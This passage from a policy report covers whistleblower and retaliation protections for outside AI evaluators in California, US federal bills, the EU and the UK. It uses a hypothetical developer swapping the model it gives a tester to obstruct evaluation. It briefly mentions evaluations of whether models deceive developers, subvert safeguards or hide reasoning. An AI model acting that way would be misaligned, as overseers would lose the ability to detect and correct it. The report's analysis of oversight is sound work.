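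California passed its own law on auditors in September 2026. The text, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" to register with the state from 2029. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it would often exclude a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. The law forbids a registered auditor to retaliate against its own employees for reporting the auditor's breaches of the rules, but it does not forbid the audited company to retaliate against the auditor or those employees.

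AB 1405 could still help the researcher indirectly. Every covered audit report must describe material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available to the auditor. If his employer left out such a gap to please the developer, it would break the law, and he could report this to the attorney general or the labor commissioner with protection from retaliation by his employer.

None of this makes audits compulsory in California. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that SB 813, a companion law, creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and that an executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations on placing them inside the leading developers. If the state adopts that idea, its current whistleblower laws would not prohibit those developers from punishing the auditors.

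### The federal bill

No federal whistleblower law is specific to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that employees of listed companies may have some protection under the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act if their report concerns securities or shareholder fraud. The main proposal for broader protection is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which senators of both parties, led by Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced in May 2025 as S.1792. The House version is H.R.3460. The Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup.

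The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect them if they report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, considered this coverage of dangers the bill's most important feature, because technology often moves faster than the law. They gave the example of a company that releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks and misdescribes its safety tests. It is unclear whether that would be illegal, and under existing law an employee who reported it might have no recourse if the company fired her.

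### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who learn of a breach in a "work-related context", regardless of who pays them. It expressly covers the self-employed, volunteers, and people working under the supervision of contractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules can count as a breach even if it doesn't violate them outright.

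The researcher would probably qualify, since he learned of the swap through his work. Only a natural person can be a reporter under the directive, but if he reported the developer, the directive would also protect his employer. The reprisals it forbids include ending a contract for goods or services early. The main doubt is geographical, because member states apply the directive through their own laws. An evaluator in California that lost access to a Californian developer might struggle to find a European court willing to hear the case.

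The UK relies on a general law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It protects "workers", a category that includes employees, agency staff and some contractors. They may report crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, miscarriages of justice and attempts to conceal any of these. They must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. An embedded evaluator might argue that he works for the developer as an agency worker does, but it would be hard to show that he is doing the company's work when he is there to examine it.

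The table shows what protection each law would give the three reporters if the developer took action against them. It assumes that the report concerns a subject the law covers and goes to a recipient the law recognises.

| Law and status | Contact | Researcher | Evaluator organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Yes, if her job involves critical safety risks | Probably not | No |
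| California Labor Code 1102.5, in force | Yes | Only against his own employer | No |
| California AB 1405, registration compulsory from 2029 | No | Only against his own employer, for reporting its breaches | No |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Yes, as an employee | Probably not | No |
| New York general whistleblower law, in force | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Yes | Only against his own employer | No |
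| EU Whistleblower Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes, through a staff member who reports |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act, in force | Yes | Against his own employer; against the developer only if he counts as its worker | No |

### How the word "employer" excludes evaluators

The federal bill shows most clearly how the gap arises. Suppose the nonprofit's researcher reports the swapped model to a federal agency and the developer closes his account the next week. He could have a claim against the developer only if he were a covered individual, and he is neither its employee nor its contractor. He might argue that the bill's definition "includes" these two groups without saying it is limited to them.

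That would not help him much, because the bill binds only employers, which it defines as those who pay a covered individual for work, and the developer pays him nothing. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms and conditions of employment or contract work, but access to another company's model is not obviously a term or condition of either.

The nonprofit employs and pays the evaluator, so the bill would stop it from punishing him for the report. If the developer pressed the nonprofit to take him off the project and it complied, he could bring a claim against the nonprofit. The developer would not be liable, so a charity with a small budget would pay for retaliation that a much larger company wanted.

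Paying evaluators would bring only some of them under the bill's protection. A freelance tester whom the developer hires directly would count as an independent contractor. Accenture's staff at Anthropic would not, on a plain reading, because Anthropic pays the firm and the firm pays them. METR takes no money from developers. The rules on independence encourage evaluators to avoid financial ties to developers, but the bill's protection depends on such a tie, so the most independent evaluators have the weakest claim to it.

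### The proposal to cover anyone with access

In July 2026, two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), proposed three changes to the federal bill's scope in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The first would protect any person to whom a developer has granted access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The second would replace "individual" with "person", a legal term that includes organisations. The third would extend the term "employer" to any entity that can influence the protected person's work for the developer through a written contract, whether or not anyone is paid.

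These changes would cover both the researcher and his organisation. They would also let an evaluator go straight to federal court when a complaint to the Labor Department is unsuitable, as it might be for an organisation that has lost access rather than a job.

The draft still keeps the bill's reference to terms and conditions of employment, so a developer could argue that letting an access agreement expire is not a forbidden act. Lawmakers would need to add loss of access, non-renewal and pressure on an evaluator's employer to the list of forbidden acts. The test of influence may also be too broad. A foundation with a grant contract or a company that supplies computing power can influence an evaluator's work. Forbidding them to retaliate would be reasonable, but a court might have trouble deciding where influence ends.

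Gitau and colleagues rely on two precedents. One is *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), a Supreme Court case brought by two employees of private companies that managed mutual funds. The funds were public companies with no employees of their own. Both workers said their employers had retaliated after they raised concerns about the funds. The court held by six votes to three that Sarbanes-Oxley protects the employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own. The majority cited the collapse of the energy company Enron, where outside accountants had been well placed to see the fraud. AI evaluators are similarly well placed to see wrongdoing at the companies whose models they test.

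But the workers in *Lawson* were suing their own employers. The case established that a contractor may not punish its own staff for reporting wrongdoing connected with its client. It does not address punishment by the company a researcher examines, which is the researcher's main problem. An unpaid evaluator may not even be the developer's contractor in the ordinary sense.

The other precedent is a federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, which protects employees of companies and nonprofits with federal contracts or grants when they report gross waste, lawbreaking connected with the contract or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Congress has an obvious reason to set conditions on public money, but a private access agreement involves none. The statute also has the same weakness as *Lawson*, because it binds the contractor and not its client. One provision comes closer to what evaluators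 need. It generally bars a contractor from punishing an employee even if a federal official asks it to. Congress evidently foresaw that a powerful client might pressure a dependent contractor. A similar rule for AI would bar an evaluator from removing its researcher at the developer's request, but it would still have to be extended to cover the developer.

The proposal models its protection for organisations on the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. That act lets a "person", including an organisation, sue on the government's behalf, but its retaliation clause protects only an "employee, contractor, or agent". The precedents therefore support protecting people who aren't on a company's payroll. But none of them clearly forbids a company from retaliating against an independent organisation that examines it for free, so Congress would be creating a new protection.

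The history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports defining who is protected broadly from the outset. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress did not correct this until 2010, eight years after the law passed. If a badly worded AI law left an evaluator unprotected, losing access could put it out of business in far less time.

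### Whether obstruction is a reportable subject

Even if lawmakers changed the definition of a covered person to include the researcher, he would still have to show that the swapped model was something he could report. If the developer promised one model in its access agreement and supplied another, it probably broke a contract. But Section 1102.5 and the federal bill protect reports that someone violated a statute or regulation, which breaking a contract ordinarily doesn't do. The UK act covers more, because tribunals have read "legal obligation" to include contractual obligations.

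In the United States, the swap becomes much easier to report once the developer lies about it. If a large developer in California publishes the flattering result as evidence that it manages catastrophic risk well, it may be making a false statement that SB 53 forbids. Before releasing a model, developers in Illinois will have to summarise the part outside evaluators played, and a misleading summary could break that state's similar ban on false statements. The contact and the researcher would need only a reasonable belief, not proof, that a violation had occurred. Deliberately giving a federal evaluator the wrong model under a false description could be a crime, since lying to a federal agency is illegal.

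The contact's report would be most useful before the evaluation ends, while someone could still insist on the right model, but the clearest violation may come weeks later, when the developer publishes the result. British law handles this timing problem better because it covers reports about obligations that someone is likely to break.

Lesser obstruction is harder still to report, because a developer that offers four days of testing instead of five, or refuses an evaluator altogether, usually breaks no American law. The Illinois audits will be an exception from 2028, when withholding necessary materials from an auditor will violate the act. An employee who reports it will then be reporting a violation of the law. Compulsory evaluation therefore helps whistleblowers even where the law adds no new protections, because it makes obstruction illegal where previously a developer would only have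 broken a promise.

Gitau and colleagues treat several things evaluators might see as reportable under applicable whistleblower laws, including selective reporting of results, tests designed to understate a model's abilities, and misrepresentation to regulators. That seems right for lying to a federal regulator, but the others seem reportable only if the developer also broke a specific rule or ignored a serious danger. Gitau and colleagues also want the federal bill to cover violations of state AI laws. This would help, because the rules an obstructive developer is most likely to break are state rules on false safety statements.

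The remaining route is to report a danger. For these reports, the federal bill requires a "failure to appropriately respond", and Gitau and colleagues want to delete those words. They argue that the reporter would have to show both that the danger exists and that the company responded inadequately, even though the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. A developer could point to a token measure and argue that it had responded. The law protecting federal employees has no such requirement.

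The wording about an inadequate response is plausibly meant to exclude reports about dangers a company is managing well, since every leading developer handles dangerous capabilities. The reporter also needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, so the burden is lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest. Still, deleting the wording looks like the better choice, because "substantial and specific" already excludes vague fears, and an employee deciding whether to risk her career should not have to guess what a court will think of her company's response.

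However, it would not help the contact, because the contact knows about a swap but not about a danger. The direct solution is to make interference with a safety evaluation reportable in its own right.

### When reporting is the job

Lawyers use the term "duty speech" for reports that people make because their job requires it. An employer may argue that someone who writes up a safety failure as part of her normal work is only doing her job and is not a whistleblower. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that states protect duty speech inconsistently and that this argument puts safety researchers, testers and evaluators at particular risk.

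California's section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking whether or not making them is part of the employee's job. SB 53's section on catastrophic risk doesn't include similar wording, but it would be strange to read an exclusion into it, since it protects only people whose job is to deal with these risks. The federal bill doesn't address the point. A separate law protects federal employees who make disclosures as part of their job, but Congress requires those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing to also show that the agency acted in reprisal for the disclosure. Ganz and Koch oppose this kind of heightened scrutiny for AI workers.

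Leaving routine test reports unprotected would be worse for evaluations than protecting them, because the people most likely to notice a swapped model are those whose job is to look. Employers have a fair concern that if every routine report counts as whistleblowing, a safety researcher who receives a bad performance review can always point to a recent report as the cause. Requiring that the report concern a listed subject would exclude most routine reports.

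Protecting duty speech would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, even though Tomek Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. American whistleblower laws mainly protect reports made within the company or to public authorities, and METR is neither part of OpenAI nor a public authority. The contact faces the same difficulty. The evaluator is the obvious person to tell about the swap, but the contact would be safer telling the attorney general.

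### The case for narrow coverage

A carelessly written whistleblower law could expose developers' secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring someone who knew them.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended a narrower law on similar grounds. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. Another argument for a narrower law is that people responsible for safety risks are likely to make better-informed reports than other employees, as the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges.

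The argument from expertise favours covering evaluators, because their job is to assess these risks. Lawmakers can better address the concern about secrets by limiting who may receive a report than by limiting who may make one, since an evaluator who tells a regulator about a swapped model gives nothing to a competitor. The institute suggests that lawmakers could protect only reports to a secure government office if developers fear leaks. Bullock and Arnold also approve of the federal bill's limits on recipients, which exclude journalists and watchdog groups.

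The harder objection is that legal protection could reduce evaluators' access, which is still mostly voluntary. If ending an agreement could lead to a lawsuit, a developer might refuse to sign one, or might choose only evaluators it expects never to complain. An evaluator that feared losing its place could also file a weak report shortly before renewal and then call any refusal to renew retaliation. Lawmakers could reduce both risks by protecting only reasonable reports to an authority and by leaving developers free to end agreements for unrelated reasons. They could not remove the first risk without making some evaluations compulsory, because a ban on retaliation does not require a developer to give evaluators access in the first place.

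## Where a report goes and what happens to it

Suppose the researcher at the nonprofit evaluator decides to report his suspicion that the developer swapped the model. He has to secure his evidence and choose a recipient. The recipient has to acknowledge the report, decide whether it has the power to act, and investigate. Then someone must tell the researcher the result and make the developer fix the problem. A report can fail at any of these steps. It can also succeed too late, because a test before release may last only a week and an official inquiry can take months.

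### Securing the evidence

The researcher's employer has the access agreement, which shows what the developer promised, and he has his own test results. The decisive evidence is the developer's record of which model it connected to his account, which he will probably never see. He saw engineers mention better results in internal messages, but he read those messages on the developer's systems and will lose them when his access ends. The METR team at Anthropic, which works on company hardware, could face the same problem.

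If he sent his employer a dated note identifying and summarising the messages, an investigator would at least know where to look. Copying the messages would be riskier, because the developer could then accuse him of a real breach of confidentiality. Some auditors might not be allowed to make even a note. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make large developers hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. It would also let developers restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets or security.

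### Telling the evaluator's managers or the developer

The researcher would normally go to his own managers first. They can ask the developer which model it supplied and perhaps get the right one before the test ends, which an outside authority probably couldn't do. They can also state their doubts in the published report. But they need the developer to renew the access agreement, and if they decide not to pursue the matter, the researcher may never learn why.

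California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to let employees who deal with critical safety risks report anonymously through an internal channel. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. The board should therefore learn of a complaint even if managers would rather it did not, though perhaps not for three months.

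The act requires only a "reasonable" process and does not specify who should run it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may not trust a channel run by the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. It also notes that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion and the company works out who she is, she may have no claim under the act.

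The researcher has no right to use this channel because he does not work for the developer. The September White House accord promises a board committee to receive evaluators' reports, which would suit him better, but no law requires the companies to set one up.

### California's authorities

Anyone can write to California's attorney general, who also runs a whistleblower hotline and must refer calls to the appropriate agency. SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to acknowledge or answer a report. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed, which may show whether any employees use this channel.

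The state's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. It must review the developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A swapped model would not count as an incident, because the definition mostly requires actual harm or a model that deceives its own developer.

SB 53 does not require either authority to keep a reporter's identity confidential, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. The act does exempt covered employees' reports from public records requests. The researcher is probably not a covered employee, so he would have to rely on other exemptions.

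Even a report that reaches the right official may not lead to any action. According to the institute's analysis, the emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. In the case of the swapped model, the clearest violation may not occur until the developer publishes the result.

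### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a dedicated whistleblowing channel in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people professionally connected to the companies the office supervises. They can anonymously send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI gave some advice on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral source, and it says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

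The researcher could use the channel from California, but doing so would not give him European protection from retaliation. His employer would find it harder to report. Organisations can use the office's separate complaint form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the act, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model developers. A third channel accepts complaints about those articles, but only from companies that build products on someone else's model. An evaluator organisation that wanted to report a swapped model would therefore have to do so through one of its staff.

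*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) sets out the office's deadlines. The office should confirm receipt within seven working days and state within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It should give feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These periods are reasonable for an investigation, but SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra model. The office could confirm receipt on time and still do so after an evaluation of that length had ended.

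The researcher's report could next fail at triage, when officials sort reports by urgency and relevance. An official might mistake it for a contract dispute between two American organisations. To see why it matters, the official would have to understand that the developer may be relying on the result to show that it has assessed its model properly, as the AI Act requires for the most capable models. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That is a respectable team, but it also has to deal with every other safety question.

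Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information and, where necessary, access to models, so it could obtain the developer's records or test the model itself. However, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". A dialogue is a sensible way to clear up a misunderstanding, but if the developer swapped the model deliberately, it would give the people responsible time to prepare an explanation. The office should therefore secure the records before it starts asking questions.

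### Legislators and the public

Legislators can draw attention to a report quickly, but they don't have to respond to it or keep it secret. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, but individual members cannot. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", but according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, it is unclear whether this includes a member of Congress. Anyone who reports to a member would therefore take a legal risk that they could avoid by writing to the attorney general.

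Going public is riskier still. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects it in two situations. In the first, the person has already reported to an authority, which has not taken appropriate action within the three or six months allowed. In the second, the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

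If European law covered the researcher, he could argue that a launch was days away and that the developer might delete its records. A court might reply that the office could have told the developer to preserve them. His case would be stronger if he had reported to the office first.

The table applies these differences to his suspicion about the swapped model.

| Recipient | Can the researcher use it? | When must he hear back? | What could it do about the swap? |
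|---|---|---|---|
| His own managers | Yes | No deadline under SB 53 | Confront the developer, or qualify the published findings |
| The developer's SB 53 channel | No right to; the contact may | Monthly updates to the reporter | Supply the right model |
| California's attorney general | Yes | No deadline under SB 53 | Sue if the developer made a false safety statement |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Receipt in 7 working days, feedback in 3 to 6 months | Demand records and access to the model |
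| Member of Congress | Yes | No deadline | Ask questions; a committee could demand documents |
| The public | Yes, at considerable legal risk | Not applicable | Put pressure on the developer |

While a test is under way, an evaluator's managers are the best people to report to, if the evaluator can trust them. A regulator is better able to obtain the records afterwards and to stop the developer from relying on the result.

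### What thirty earlier cases show

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides some evidence on how whistleblowers have chosen among such recipients. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The study records up to 58 facts about each, taken from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the facts were uncertain, it gives a range whose upper end counts every unclear case.

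Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone outside their organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unfair dismissal. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. Only four (13%) sought anonymity. All four obtained it at first, but two later had their identities exposed.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled famous and successful whistleblowers, which leaves out people who quietly persuaded a manager to fix a problem and people whom everyone ignored. This probably exaggerates the shift towards outsiders, although they cite an earlier study that found the same pattern. The 13% figure is also a poor guide to how many whistleblowers stay anonymous, because anonymous people seldom become famous. The retaliation figure may be too high, since a dismissal makes a better news story.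 Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The study is also less informative about evaluators than about employees, because at least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders and only two were certainly not. The pattern fits the contact much better than the researcher. It suggests that the contact may eventually want an outside recipient even if she starts with the internal channel, so she should know from the start which outside recipients the law recognises.

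At least 40% of the 30 had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their report. Those doubts can be justified when an office receives more reports than it can read. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), received about 25,000 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 fiscal year. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that its whistleblower programme had only 30 to 50 employees to sort them. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but it would need people who could tell a swapped model from an ordinary drop in performance. Beri and Baker also want such an office to offer advice, because people under stress may struggle to judge whether what they saw was a violation.

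### Anonymity when six people had access

Anonymity protects a source best when many people could have sent the report, which is seldom true for evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems. Suppose one member of a team that size sends an anonymous report about a developer. If the developer suspects all six equally, each has a one-in-six chance of being the source. The chance rises to one in three if the report mentions a meeting that only three of them attended, and to one in two if it also quotes a message that only two of those three received. The developer may also have logs that show who opened the message and when.

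An investigator needs details that could identify the reporter. With the date of the test and the name of the model, an official could request the right records, but the developer would also know which team to suspect. A reporter who leaves these details out, and says only that "a developer" misled "an evaluator" this year, is almost perfectly protected, but the report is almost useless to an investigator.

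If all six work for the same organisation, the developer can retaliate without identifying who made the report, by letting the organisation's access agreement lapse. The developer may also guess wrongly and ask the organisation to remove a colleague who made no report from the project.

The Institute for Law & AI expects companies to be able to identify many of the employees who use their internal channels, particularly if only staff in risk roles have access. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them. Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the company can claim it did not know who made the report. Beri and Baker suggest that some whistleblowers go public partly for this reason.

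An authority can investigate in ways that make the reporter harder to identify. It could request the records of every model the developer supplied to any outside evaluator in the past six months, instead of asking about one test on one day. Such a broad request would reveal little about who had complained, or whether anyone had. A secure inbox like the AI Office's also helps, because the reporter can start with a general account and add details once she knows the office is competent and interested.

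For a very small team, it may be better for the organisation to make the report itself. The developer then has no individual to look for, although the organisation still risks losing its access. That risk should be smaller if the law makes such reports a routine part of every evaluation.

### The FRONTIER Act's route for licensed evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would do this for the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its strictest rules would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO),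 licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risks.

The IVO would have a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and to any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The developer could impose security rules only if they were reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would then report at least every six months, on this timetable:

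- The IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

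Simultaneous delivery prevents the developer from delaying or rewriting a report before the government sees it. The bill is weaker on the annual compliance audits, because those auditors would report to the developer, which would have 30 days to pass a copy to the authorities. Even an IVO might face informal pressure, since the bill does not forbid it from showing the developer a draft.

The IVO must describe any material limit on its scope, access or information, and its lead assessor must certify that the report omits nothing material. If the researcher worked for an IVO and his managers knew the model had been swapped, they could not lawfully keep quiet to preserve the relationship with the company, and the IVO could lose its licence if they did. If they discovered the swap later and concluded that it invalidated their earlier finding, they would have seven days to send a supplementary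 report. The department could then order a new assessment to reproduce or validate the original result, the remedy that best fits a swapped model.

The IVO could also refer violations of the bill's verification rules to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had opted in. Refusing necessary access would be a violation, and supplying the wrong model probably would be too. If the IVO determined that inadequate control of a model's risks posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days.

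The bill as introduced has nine sections, and none forbids retaliation against an IVO, its staff or a developer's employees. It does give IVOs immunity from most lawsuits over losses that a catastrophic risk causes. That would protect them from victims' claims but would not obviously stop a developer from suing over a breach of confidentiality. The developer also chooses its IVO, and the bill does not prevent it from switching to another after a critical report. Commerce might be able to restrict this through its licensing rules, but it would be safer for Congress to do so in the bill.

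### The 72-hour duty in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the deadline as 72 hours after they complete their assessment.

Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, gives evaluators the same three days to report as the FRONTIER Act, but counts them from the end of the assessment instead of from the finding of imminent danger. Suppose an evaluator concludes on the third day of a six-week assessment that a model poses an imminent danger. It would have to report by the sixth day under the FRONTIER Act, but could wait until the forty-fifth under Anthropic's draft. A responsible evaluator would presumably report sooner, but an evaluator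 afraid of the developer could lawfully wait.

Anthropic's draft would also give the government less power to respond than the FRONTIER Act would. The department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary order the halt. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If he is right, it would be especially harmful for an evaluator to report late or timidly.

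Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists protecting whistleblowers among the duties the draft gives developers. In a statement Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft lets states keep making whistleblower laws. He also said the company was still working on requirements for evaluators and on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for a lenient evaluator. None of this establishes that the draft would protect an evaluator from the developer it reports.

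Neither 72-hour duty covers obstruction in itself. Both arise only when the evaluator recognises a danger, so a developer that successfully hid the evidence would prevent them from arising.

### A right to report or a duty

An evaluator with a right to report but no duty to do so has to choose whether to report, and the developer can hold that choice against the evaluator. With a duty to report, the evaluator can tell the developer that the law required it, and the developer gains less by switching to a competitor that has the same duty. A duty also helps a researcher argue with cautious managers, because the organisation could lose its licence for staying silent.

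The main objection to a reporting duty is that developers may become more guarded. An engineer who knows that an evaluator must pass certain conclusions to the government may answer only what she is asked, or ask a lawyer to join the meeting. METR has learned much of what it knows about developers through voluntary cooperation, and a duty could make the next investigation less informative. Nobody can yet measure this effect for the 72-hour duties, because Congress has passed neither bill. The effect would probably be largest under a broad or vague duty, because staff could not tell which remarks might trigger a report.

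A duty to report can also distort evaluators' judgement. If evaluators had to report every doubt, they might send many weak reports to protect themselves, and officials would have trouble finding the serious cases. If the duty begins only when an evaluator "determines" that a risk is imminent, a nervous evaluator can put off deciding.

These objections are much weaker when the subject is obstruction. A developer already knows which records it refused to provide and how many days it allowed, so reporting those facts betrays no one's confidence and takes little judgement. The law should therefore require evaluators to report what they asked for and what they received, as the FRONTIER Act would for IVOs. Accusing the developer of breaking the law is more serious and depends on disputed facts and motives, so it makes sense to let evaluators decide whether to make that referral.

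Imminent catastrophic danger is a harder case because evaluators may depend on frank conversations to discover it. A duty to report it still seems right, since silence could do enormous harm and the high threshold should keep reports rare. If the developer complains, the evaluator can answer that the report was required. But the developer could still decline to renew the agreement, so a duty to report also needs a ban on retaliation.

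## Confidentiality terms and the right to publish

A ban on retaliation does little for an evaluator who has already agreed to keep findings confidential. Suppose the nonprofit's access agreement treats everything its staff learn at the developer as confidential and lets them publish only with the developer's written consent. If the researcher concludes that he tested the wrong model, the developer can block publication by refusing consent or never answering, without closing his account or complaining to his employer. If the nonprofit publishes anyway, it breaches the contract.

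Reuters saw a contract that can stop an AI evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Companies in most industries restrict their suppliers in the same way, but the restriction matters more in AI evaluation because the facts a developer most wants to keep secret, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones readers need to judge the model's risks.

A contract can also protect an evaluator. For an evaluation organisation, it may be the only protection available, since whistleblower laws mostly don't cover organisations. If the contract names the model the developer must supply, supplying a different one is a breach that the evaluator can prove and sue over. The contract can also give the evaluator final say over its findings and forbid the developer from ending access because of them.

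### Anthropic's terms for METR

Amodei promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October, in the negotiations that followed, both companies were still asking for strict control over publication. One of the two sources said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

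Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, it cannot veto findings about its risks, incidents and practices by the six METR employees working there. It can require redactions, but only of narrowly defined kinds of information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among them. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

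Redactions are easier to check when they are limited to fixed categories, because whether a passage contains customer data doesn't depend on the developer's motives. METR, which has seen the redacted text, can tell readers if it thinks Anthropic has applied a category too broadly.

So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
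- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.
- The third tier adds access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic says it reserves approval over newer evaluators' reports because they are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship. New evaluators probably do make more mistakes, but a right to comment on drafts would be enough for Anthropic to get those mistakes corrected. A right of approval also lets it block an accurate draft. The arrangement gives the weakest rights to the evaluators with the least reputation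 to protect them, and gives them a reason to be agreeable while they wait to move up a tier.

### OpenAI's terms for four evaluators

The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November are narrower, and they differ a good deal from one another. Mowshowitz sets out their scope:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims about whether models subvert their safeguards, including that training did not encourage them to and that their reasoning would give them away.
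- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
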